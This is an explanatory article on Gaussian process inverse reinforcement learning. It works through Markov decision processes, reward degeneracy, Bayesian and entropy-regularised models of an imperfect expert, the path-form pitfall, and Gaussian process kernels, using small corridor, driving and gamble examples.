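# Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from an entropy-regularised expert

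## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL) infers what an expert is trying to achieve from a record of what the expert does, such as a driver's speeds and lane changes on a highway. It produces a reward function, which gives every situation a number, with higher numbers for situations the expert seeks than for those the expert avoids. A machine can then plan its own behaviour to collect as much of that reward as possible. Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced the method in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) and tested it on small artificial worlds and simulated driving.

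GPIRL is based on two assumptions. The first is that the expert is good but imperfect. The better an action is in the long run, the more often the expert takes it, and the expert chooses almost at random between actions that are nearly equally good. The second is that the reward depends on measurable features of the situation, such as the distance to the nearest car, and that situations with similar features usually have similar rewards. GPIRL expresses this expected similarity mathematically with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions.

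### States, policies and values

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a battery charger in cell 3. The cells are the states of the MDP, and the robot has two actions, left and right. Transition probabilities specify where each action leads. Here they are all 0 or 1, since the robot always moves one cell in the direction it chose, or stays put if a wall is in the way. On a slippery floor, the same action could lead to several cells, each with its own probability. The reward function r gives 1 for every time step in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. Finally, the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. In this example, γ = 0.9.

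A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

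Under the policy of always going right, a robot in cell 3 presses against the end wall and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Cell 2 is one step away, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of cell 1 is 8.1. A robot in cell 2 that went left once and then always right would get 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. That is less than 9, so right is the better action there. A policy is optimal if it picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state, and always going right does this in all three cells.

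### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. The IRL learner knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward r. Instead, it has demonstrations, which list the states the expert visited and the action the expert took in each.

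People infer rewards from behaviour partly because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and the nuisance of changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could state the right weights, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

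Simply copying the demonstrations can fail when conditions change. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that replaying an expert's path down the highway would not work, because the traffic is different every time. Even a policy that covers every state of the original environment can fail in a slightly altered one. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a change in how noisily actions take effect can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays as good as before. If someone moves the charger in the corridor to cell 1, the copied policy still sends the robot right, away from the charger, whereas a learner with the reward "1 at the charger" can recompute the best policy and go left.

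The reward can also be of interest in itself. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), mentioned models of how humans and animals learn, and poker programs that infer an opponent's fondness for certain hands. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that shares a human's reward without knowing at first what it is, and proposes this as a formal definition of the problem of aligning an autonomous system's values with those of the people around it.

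### Why behaviour alone does not settle the reward

Suppose the learner watches the robot go right from every cell. A reward of 1 in cell 3 explains this behaviour, as does a reward of 100 there or a penalty of 1 in each of the other two cells. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, because every Q-value is then 0, so all actions tie and every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell drew attention to this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. More data does not solve the problem because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch noted, the reward remains undetermined even for a learner with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

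Ruling out the all-zero reward would not be enough, because several sensible rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir described a small MDP in which the expert keeps returning to one state. The expert's preferred action there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The expert may value the first state itself, but the behaviour also fits an expert who values either of the other two and returns to the first in order to reach it.

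Ng and Russell used a tie-breaking rule. The rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and among these they looked for one that maximises the margin between the expert's actions and the next best. This criterion disfavours the all-zero reward, under which all actions are equally good. As Jordan Alexander explained in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), they also capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. They solved the resulting problem with linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation technique.

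This works as long as the expert never errs. Suppose the robot goes right from every cell as before, except that it once goes left from cell 2. Left and right can both be optimal in cell 2 only if cells 1 and 3 have the same value. Going right from cell 1 is optimal only if cell 2's value is at least cell 1's, and staying in cell 3 is optimal only if cell 3's value is at least cell 2's. All three values must then be equal, which forces the reward to be the same in every cell. A learner that assumes the expert is always optimal can therefore infer only a constant reward, which carries no information.

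### Bayes' rule for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir proposed to treat the expert's actions as evidence. Instead of asking which rewards are strictly consistent with the demonstrations D, the learner asks how probable each reward is in their light. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) × P(r)

The prior, P(r), is the probability of a reward r before any demonstrations are observed. The likelihood, P(D | r), is the probability that an expert with that reward would produce the demonstrations D. The posterior, P(r | D), is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all rewards add up to one.

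The corridor shows how this deals with both difficulties. Suppose there are three candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of one third: a reward in cell 3, a reward in cell 1, or no reward anywhere. As a crude model of an imperfect expert, suppose also that the robot takes the better action 80% of the time and chooses between tied actions with equal probability.

| Candidate reward | Chance of a move right | After three moves right | After three moves right and one left |
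|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cell 3 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Wants cell 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Wants nothing | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The all-zero reward now implies aimless behaviour, so behaviour with a clear direction is evidence against it. The slip to the left makes the leading candidate reward less probable but does not rule it out.

Some reward functions can't be distinguished by any amount of observed behaviour. For example, a reward of 1 in cell 3 and a penalty of 1 in each of the other cells differ only by a constant. The difference between the Q-values of left and right is therefore the same under both rewards in every cell, so an entropy-regularised expert would behave identically. Since the two rewards have the same likelihood, only the prior can favour one over the other.

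Ramachandran and Amir listed several priors that treat each state separately, including a uniform prior for when nothing is known about the reward and a Laplace prior, sharply peaked at zero, for when most states are expected to have rewards near zero. They proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete and optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under the Laplace prior, so its tie-breaking rule is equivalent to assuming that prior. For adventure games, where an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, they used a prior that links neighbouring states, because two situations that differ in one detail probably have related rewards. A Gaussian process extends this idea by linking all states according to how similar their features are.

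Bayesian IRL methods differ in their likelihood and prior. GPIRL derives its likelihood from a model of an expert who balances reward against randomness, and it uses a Gaussian process as its prior. Both choices affect how far the inferred reward can be trusted.

### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Before Gaussian processes, most methods assumed a much simpler form of reward. A designer picked a set of features f₁, …, fₖ, and the reward was their weighted sum:

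r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

The learner then had to find only the weights. When Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid, it had to find 64 feature weights instead of a separate reward for each of the 16,384 states. A reward defined by features can also be reused in a new environment, since a weight on "distance to the charger" still has meaning in a different building, while a reward for "cell 3" does not.

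This form is also mathematically convenient, because if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of the discounted feature totals it accumulates. In the corridor, let the only feature be 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. If the robot starts from cell 1 and always goes right, it accumulates a discounted total of 8.1, so the policy is worth 8.1 if the weight is 1 and 16.2 if the weight is 2. A learner who matches the expert's feature totals therefore does exactly as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this fact and acknowledged that, as a result, the algorithm may never find the expert's actual reward.

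Weighted sums can do well on real data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. They learned the weights from GPS records of 25 taxi drivers. On held-out trips, their most likely route matched the driver's route for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% when always predicting the fastest route.

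A reward that is a weighted sum of features cannot represent a driver's rule such as "fast is good unless police are near". Let one feature be 1 if the car is going fast and another be 1 if a police car is close, with weights w₁ and w₂. Going fast rather than slowly adds w₁ to the reward whether or not police are near, so no choice of weights can make speed good in one case and bad in the other. A negative w₂ lowers the reward near police cars at any speed, which if anything gives the driver a reason to get past them quickly.

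A designer could fix this by adding a feature that is 1 only when the car is fast and police are near. With a weight of 1 on speed and −2 on the new feature, speeding past police is penalised with a reward of −1. But the designer has to suspect the rule to add the feature, and the purpose of inferring the reward was to discover the rule. The driving task that Levine and colleagues used is more complicated. Their driver goes as fast as possible, but at most twice the speed of the surrounding traffic when a police vehicle is less than two car-lengths away. The features are distances to cars and motorcycles, civilian and police, in each lane, ahead and behind. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, and each needs a threshold.

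How much this matters depends on the task. Abbeel and Ng showed that if a weighted sum misses the true reward by a small amount in every state, the learner's performance falls only in proportion to that error. Levine and colleagues conceded that older linear methods should do about as well as GPIRL when given the right features, and that they had chosen experiments that were hard for those methods. They added that in practice it is often difficult to make sure the features are right.

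### The road to 2011

Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Ng published the first algorithms for it, the last of which needed only recorded trajectories instead of a complete policy. All of them assumed that the expert was optimal. Ramachandran and Amir dropped that assumption in 2007. They modelled the probability of an action as growing exponentially with its optimal Q-value, and sampled rewards from the posterior. In tests on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states with somewhat suboptimal simulated experts, their method came closer to the true reward and to optimal behaviour than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

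In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues modelled an imperfect expert differently. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the expert's feature totals, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, reasoning that any other would assume preferences the data don't support. In a deterministic world, the probability of a path under this distribution is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The reward was still a weighted sum of features. Other methods learned nonlinear rewards by constructing new features from old ones, but they assumed an optimal expert.

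Two groups independently applied Gaussian processes to inverse reinforcement learning in 2011. Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, put a Gaussian process prior on the reward and treated the demonstrations as preferences between actions. Levine and colleagues' method, GPIRL, kept Ziebart and colleagues' model of the expert but replaced the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process. They described it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first method to learn a nonlinear reward while reasoning probabilistically about an imperfect expert. That claim is open to dispute, because Qiao and Beling had presented their paper a few months earlier and also allowed for noise in the expert's choices. GPIRL differs more clearly in how it handles features. It learns a separate relevance weight for each one, so a designer can supply many and let the method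 discard those that are irrelevant to the expert's behaviour.

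## The expert as an entropy-regularised decision-maker

To apply Bayes' rule, the learner needs a formula for the probability of each action under a given reward. The crude model of the corridor robot assumed that it took the better action 80% of the time in every cell, however much was at stake. GPIRL instead derives the probabilities by assuming that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by a positive number λ, the temperature. The expert acts almost optimally when the temperature is low and almost randomly when it is high.

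### The objective

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If a policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), its entropy in that state is

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all actions and the logarithm is natural. With two actions, the entropy is 0 if the expert always takes the same one, 0.33 if the split is 90 to 10, and log 2, or 0.69, if it is even. An even split over n actions has entropy log n, the highest possible.

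The entropy-regularised policy is the one that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ) + λ H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

where E is the average over everything that could happen and t counts time steps from 0. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, state the problem in this form. The bonus accrues at every future step as well as now. An expert with this objective therefore has some reason to head for places where many actions are about equally good, because acting randomly there costs nothing.

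### From the objective to the policy

Three equations describe the solution:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

The first is the usual equation for Q-values, except that V is the soft value, which counts future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. The other two follow from a short argument about a single choice.

Suppose the expert is in state s and knows the soft Q-value of every action. If it takes each action with probability p(a), it can expect a total of

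Σ p(a) Q(s, a) − λ Σ p(a) log p(a)

and it wants the probabilities that make this as large as possible. Shifting a little probability from one action to another changes the total at a rate equal to the difference between the two actions in the quantity Q(s, a) − λ log p(a). At the maximum no shift can help, so this quantity must be the same for all actions. Call the common amount V(s). Solving for p(a) gives the third equation. Since the probabilities add up to one, the sum of exp(Q(s, a) / λ) must equal exp(V(s) / λ), and taking logarithms gives the second.

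V(s) is also the maximum of the total above, because that total is the average of Q(s, a) − λ log p(a) over the expert's actions, and this quantity equals V(s) for each action. V can therefore stand for the value of the next state in the first equation.

For two actions with Q-values 2 and 1, the formulas give:

| Temperature λ | Chance of the better action | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 2.00 |
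| 1 | 73% | 2.31 |
| 4 | 56% | 4.30 |

An optimal expert would always take the better action, and the state would be worth 2. At λ = 1, the expert's average Q-value is 1.73 and the entropy bonus adds 0.58, giving a soft value of 2.31. The soft value is never below the highest Q-value and never exceeds it by more than λ log n, where n is the number of actions. As λ approaches zero, the soft value approaches the highest Q-value and the expert becomes optimal.

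### Solving the equations

The equations are circular, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. Soft value iteration solves them by starting from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and applying the first two equations repeatedly. In the corridor with λ = 1, the first pass gives cells 1 to 3 the values 0.69, 0.69 and 1.69, and the second gives 1.32, 1.86 and 2.86. The values settle at 11.12, 11.91 and 13.05. They are higher than the ordinary values of 8.1, 9 and 10 because they include the bonuses. The third equation then gives a policy in which the robot goes right 67% of the time in cell 1, 85% in cell 2 and 74% in cell 3.

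The process converges because each pass multiplies the largest gap between any two guesses for V by at most γ. If two guesses differ by at most Δ in any state, averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so the resulting Q-values differ by at most γΔ. Each term exp(Q / λ) then differs by a factor of at most exp(γΔ / λ), and so does the sum of these terms. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by λ gives new values of V that differ by at most γΔ. If one guess is the true solution, which a pass leaves unchanged, each pass multiplies the largest error of the other by at most γ. In the corridor, the largest error starts at 13.05 and is below 0.0004 after 100 passes.

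The same reasoning rules out a second solution, because each pass would bring two different solutions closer together, yet a pass leaves any solution unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof. Each reward therefore leads to exactly one entropy-regularised policy, whereas a reward can have many optimal policies if actions tie. But a learner has to solve the equations again for every reward it tries, and the number of passes grows as γ approaches 1. Reaching the same accuracy takes roughly ten times as many passes with γ = 0.99 as with γ = 0.9.

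### What "approximately optimal" means

With two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(gap / λ), where the gap is the difference between their soft Q-values. At λ = 1, the expert picks the worse action 48% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 27% when it is 1, 0.7% when it is 5, and about once in 22,000 choices when it is 10. Levine and colleagues describe such a policy as "more deterministic when the stakes are high".

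The corridor robot is most reliable in cell 2 because a wrong move there loses it two steps of charging, compared with one in either of the other cells.

An expert that is approximately optimal in this sense can still lose considerable reward, because its small errors are frequent and add up. Starting from cell 1, the corridor robot at λ = 1 collects an expected discounted reward of 5.6, compared with 8.1 for an optimal robot.

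### The probability of the demonstrations

The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of the recorded actions. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log P(D | r) = Σ log π(a | s) = (1 / λ) Σ (Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum runs over every recorded state-action pair. The probability of the whole record also depends on the chance outcomes of the actions, but the learner can leave these out because they depend on the transition probabilities and not on the reward. Each term is at most zero, and is close to zero if an expert with reward r would almost always have taken the recorded action. Q and V depend on rewards further along the expert's path, so a single recorded action can be evidence about states the expert has not yet reached.

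This likelihood can replace the crude 80% rule in the corridor. Suppose the robot moves right once from each cell and then moves left once, from either cell 1 or cell 2. The three candidate rewards are again equally probable at the start. The reward is 1 in the desired cell, and λ = 1.

| Candidate reward | After three moves right | With a left from cell 1 | With a left from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
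| Wants cell 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Wants cell 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Wants nothing | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Under the crude rule, the location of the slip made no difference. Here, a slip in cell 1 loses little reward, and a robot heading for cell 3 makes it about a third of the time, so seeing it barely changes the inference about the robot's goal. The same slip in cell 2 loses much more reward, so seeing it makes it as probable that the robot has no goal as that it is heading for cell 3.

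### Temperature and the scale of the reward

No amount of behaviour can reveal the temperature and the size of the reward separately. Suppose Q and V solve the equations for a reward r and temperature λ. Now multiply both r and λ by some constant c > 0. The first equation still holds if Q and V also grow by a factor of c. So does the second, because

cλ log Σ exp(cQ(s, a) / cλ) = cλ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ) = cV(s)

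Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive constant c leaves every action's probability unchanged, because c cancels in the policy. For example, a robot with a reward of 1 at the charger and a temperature of 1 behaves exactly like one with a reward of 100 and a temperature of 100, so an observer can learn only the ratio of reward to temperature.

Levine and colleagues accordingly leave λ out of their formulas, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. This convention is still common. For example, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) fix the temperature at 1 "without loss of generality" in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the size of the rewards then controls how random the expert's choices are, and that an optimal expert corresponds to the limit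 of infinitely large rewards.

If GPIRL finds rewards twice as large for one driver as for another, the first driver may care twice as much or may be half as erratic. Fixing λ also assumes that the temperature is the same in every state. A driver who pays close attention on the motorway but little in car parks would not fit a single temperature, and the learner would attribute the difference to weaker preferences in car parks.

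### Three other models of the expert

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), most IRL algorithms assume an expert that is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or, as described here, entropy-regularised. Another model, the path form, is easy to confuse with the entropy-regularised policy, but it assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions.

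Two small problems bring out the differences. In the first, which comes from Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper, three routes with the same total reward lead from A to B. One is separate from the start, while the other two share their first stretch and then fork. In the second, the expert chooses between a sure reward of 0 and a fair gamble that pays +3 or −3. With no discounting and a temperature of 1, the models predict:

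| Model | Takes the separate route | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | any split | any split |
| Boltzmann-rational | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy-regularised | 33% | 50% |
| Path form | 33% | 91% |

An optimal expert never takes an action that is worse than another, but the model does not specify how the expert chooses between equally good actions. In both problems the actions are equally good, so the model does not predict which one the expert will take.

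A Boltzmann-rational expert, the model Ramachandran and Amir used, takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-value and the rationality coefficient β corresponds to 1 / λ. The entropy-regularised expert's formula has the same form but uses different Q-values. The Boltzmann-rational expert evaluates each action as if all its later choices would be optimal, even though they will be as noisy as the present one. The entropy-regularised expert takes its own later noise into account and includes the later entropy bonuses.

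At A, both first moves have the same optimal Q-value, so the Boltzmann-rational expert splits evenly between them. It splits evenly again at the fork, so each of the two joined routes has a probability of 25%. For the entropy-regularised expert, the stretch that leads to the fork is worth an additional log 2 because the expert can choose freely there. It therefore takes this stretch twice as often as the separate route, and each of the three routes has a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues regarded this as an advantage of their model, since routes with equal rewards should be equally probable, and under the Boltzmann-rational model the route probabilities can even change on the return trip from B to A. In their taxi data, the most likely route under the Boltzmann-rational model matched 77.3% of the distance driven, compared with 78.8% under their own model.

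The two models often make similar predictions. In the corridor, the Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 goes right 69%, 85% and 71% of the time in the three cells, compared with 67%, 85% and 74% for the entropy-regularised robot. Both models also share the weakness that their predictions depend on how the designer lists the actions. If the worse of two actions with Q-values 2 and 1 is listed twice under different names, the predicted chance of choosing the better one falls from 73% to 58%, although the expert's situation hasn't changed.

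Other noise models are possible as well, such as Qiao and Beling's, in which Gaussian noise disturbs comparisons between pairs of actions.

### The path form and the treatment of luck

The path form is Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 rule that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and Levine and colleagues describe GPIRL's expert in the same words. The description is accurate as long as actions have certain outcomes. When chance plays a part, the usual extension multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its chance events:

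P(path) ∝ (product of the transition probabilities) × exp(total reward)

Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation, on the assumption that random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour.

The gamble shows how the path form can go wrong. The gamble and the sure option both have an expected reward of 0, so both have a soft Q-value of 0 and the entropy-regularised expert chooses the gamble 50% of the time. In the path form, the sure option has weight exp(0) = 1, winning has weight 0.5 × exp(3) = 10.04, and losing has weight 0.5 × exp(−3) = 0.02. The two gambling paths together account for 10.07 of the total weight of 11.07, so the path form gives the gamble a probability of 91%.

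The expert in the path form gambles so readily because the formula treats luck as if it were chosen. Of the probability that it gives to gambling, 99.8% belongs to the winning path, although the coin is fair. An expert can choose to gamble but cannot choose to win. Levine traced the problem to the equation for Q, where the path form replaces the average value of the next state with

log Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

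One very good outcome can dominate this expression even if it is unlikely and the alternatives are terrible. For the gamble, the expression is 2.31 instead of 0. Levine called the resulting behaviour risk-seeking and undesirable in many cases, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a more extreme example. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or try a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a state worth −100. For a small enough discount factor, the path form predicts that the agent prefers the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return.

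A learner that uses the path form makes the opposite error. Suppose it watches an expert who gambles half the time. The path form predicts far more gambling than that, so the learner can match the expert's behaviour only by lowering the reward it infers for the gamble's outcomes by 2.31. It would conclude that the expert dislikes something about gambling, when the expert is indifferent.

The path form and the entropy-regularised policy agree when the starting state is fixed, transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. The probability of a path under the policy is then the product of exp(Q − V) over its steps, where each Q is the immediate reward plus the next V. Every V but the first cancels, leaving the exponential of the total reward divided by a constant. With discounting, each Q contains γV instead of V, so the V terms no longer cancel. Gleave and Toyer restore the cancellation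 by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γᵗ, but the result is no longer a true probability.

Although Levine and colleagues describe the expert using the path form, their algorithm averages over next states, as in the three equations above. GPIRL therefore does not attribute chance outcomes to the expert's choices. This matters for their experiments because in one of their test worlds each action has a 30% chance of sending the agent in a random direction.

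Other authors still conflate the two. Wantlin and colleagues give the path form, with general transition probabilities, as the likelihood of a path under the entropy-regularised policy. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out a similar error in earlier work and corrects it by replacing the rewards in the formula with soft Q-values. Cao and colleagues interpret the path form differently. They argue that if the chance events in it really follow the transition probabilities, the value function must in effect be constant and the expert is myopic, choosing each action only for its immediate reward.

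### Reasons for the model

The main theoretical argument comes from the principle of maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) set out in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Like the 2008 model, the principle selects the most random behaviour that reproduces the expert's average feature totals.

When outcomes are uncertain, the entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it would favour actions with unpredictable consequences. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey instead maximise the causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each action given only what the expert knew when choosing it. For example, a driver's choice of turning cannot depend on a traffic jam the driver cannot yet see. The policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the required feature totals satisfies the soft equations with λ = 1. The reward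 in those equations is a weighted sum of the features, with one weight for each total.

They also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy gives the best worst-case predictions of the expert's actions. Each prediction assigns probabilities to the expert's next action. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action the expert takes, so it grows as that probability falls. Over all expert behaviour consistent with the known feature totals, this policy's predictions have the lowest worst-case average penalty.

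This is a good reason to predict with the model when little is known about the expert, but it isn't evidence that experts value randomness, or even that they maximise anything. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey advised treating the utilities in their model as quantities for inferring a probability distribution over decisions. The guarantee also requires that the transition probabilities are known, the policy matches the feature totals, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. GPIRL deliberately drops the last condition. Gleave and Toyer note that with a nonlinear reward the feature-matching justification no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice. The soft equations are therefore a modelling assumption in GPIRL rather than a consequence of the principle.

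Levine and colleagues gave the more practical reason that the likelihood is differentiable. An optimal policy can change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. If one action has a Q-value of 2 and another's rises from 1 to 1.9 and then to 2.1, an optimal expert still always takes the first action at 1.9 but always takes the second at 2.1. For an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1, the probability of the first action falls smoothly from 73% to 52% and then to 48%. An algorithm can therefore calculate how a small change to any reward would affect the likelihood, and improve its estimate step by step. This makes the model convenient but isn't evidence that it is true. Levine and colleagues added that a complete stochastic policy uniquely determines the reward, but Cao and colleagues later proved that it does not if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state.

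The model also tolerates noise, since it gives every action a positive probability and so rules out no set of demonstrations. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested this on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect hovering flights by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, then used two methods to learn a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) from the flights. The first, a margin-based method that searches for costs under which the demonstrations are optimal, did poorly because no cost function made such flights optimal. The second was maximum causal entropy, and the controller that was optimal for its learned costs performed at least as well as the demonstrations when judged by the true costs. The test favoured maximum causal entropy, because the errors were random disturbances around optimal behaviour, which is close to what the model assumes.

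Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy bonus roughly captures a psychological preference for plans that are not sensitive to mistakes. For example, a traveller with limited attention may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would be a serious setback. The bonus captures this preference only in part. Suppose the fast route is worth 1 with the right connection and −9 with the wrong one, while the slow route can be completed in two ways, each worth 0.5. At λ = 1, the fast route has a soft value of 1.00 and the slow route 1.19, so the entropy-regularised traveller takes the slow route 55% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational traveller takes it 38% of the time. But if there is only one way to complete the slow route, its soft value drops to 0.5 and the entropy-regularised traveller also takes it only 38% of the time, even though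 the fast route is just as risky as before. Adding a disastrous option to a state never lowers its soft value, so the model describes a preference for having several good options rather than an aversion to mistakes.

The expert's apparent errors may be optimal choices based on information the observer lacks. Economists have long used a model called dynamic discrete choice, in which a person always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a shock that only that person can see. Kang proves that if the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution and are independent across actions and time steps, this person has the same policy and produces the same distribution of paths as the entropy-regularised expert. Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish the two. For example, an unexpected left turn may be a mistake, or the driver may have had a good reason that the features do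 not record.

Either way, the model requires the deviations to be independent from step to step. A driver who avoids a certain bridge every day because of a mistaken belief about its tolls violates this assumption. The model cannot represent a consistent mistake, so the learner will infer that the driver dislikes the bridge.

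## A Gaussian process as a prior over reward functions

Many rewards explain the recorded actions about equally well, and the actions provide little information about situations the expert never came near. GPIRL therefore has to rely on its prior, a Gaussian process (GP), to choose among these rewards and to estimate the reward in those situations.

### From one state to any number of states

Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner treats the reward of a single state as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance β. With β = 1, the reward lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. For two states, the learner also needs a covariance, which specifies how closely the two rewards vary together. The two rewards are always the same if the covariance equals the variance, while knowing one doesn't help predict the other if the covariance is 0.

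For n states, the list of rewards r has the distribution N(0, K), where K is an n by n matrix that holds the covariance of every pair of rewards. Its density is

p(r) = (2π)^(−n/2) |K|^(−1/2) exp(−½ rᵀK⁻¹r)

where |K| is the determinant of K and K⁻¹ its inverse. A function called the kernel fills in the matrix. The entry for states i and j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ), where xᵢ is the list of features of state i. Because the kernel gives a covariance for any two points in feature space, it also covers states in environments the learner has never encountered.

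A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the rewards at all points in feature space. The standard account is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006). Its chapter *Regression* notes that the definition requires consistency, meaning that considering more states must not change the distribution of the rewards at the original ones. A kernel guarantees this because an extra state only adds a row and a column to the covariance matrix K.

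A measure of similarity can serve as a kernel only if it gives no weighted sum of the function's values a negative variance (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). Suppose three rewards each had variance 1, with covariances of 0.9 between the first and second, 0.9 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third. The variance of r₁ − r₂ + r₃ would be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which is impossible.

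### GPIRL's kernel

Levine and colleagues use the kernel

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Λ (x − x′))

Here β is the variance of the reward, not the rationality coefficient of a Boltzmann-rational expert. Λ is a diagonal matrix with one relevance weight for each feature, so the exponent is −½ times a weighted sum of squared feature differences. The covariance is β for two states with the same features and falls towards 0 as their features diverge.

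The driver who likes speed except near police provides a small example, with the same two yes-or-no features for speed and police. Set β and both relevance weights to 1. Two states that differ in one feature have covariance exp(−½) = 0.61, and two that differ in both have exp(−1) = 0.37. For three of the four possible states, K is:

| | Slow, no police | Fast, no police | Slow, police |
|---|---|---|---|
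| Slow, no police | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Fast, no police | 0.61 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Slow, police | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1 |

### Predicting the reward of a new state

If the learner knew the rewards r of these three states, it could predict the reward of the fourth, driving fast near police. Let k* be the list of covariances between the new state's reward and the known ones. The new reward then has a Gaussian distribution with

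mean = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ r

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

The mean is a weighted sum of the known rewards. k* gives more weight to states similar to the new one, and K⁻¹ corrects for overlap among the known states. In the example, the weights are 0.61 for "fast, no police", 0.61 for "slow, police" and −0.37 for "slow, no police". The last weight is negative because the first two states both resemble "slow, no police", so adding their rewards counts what they share with it twice.

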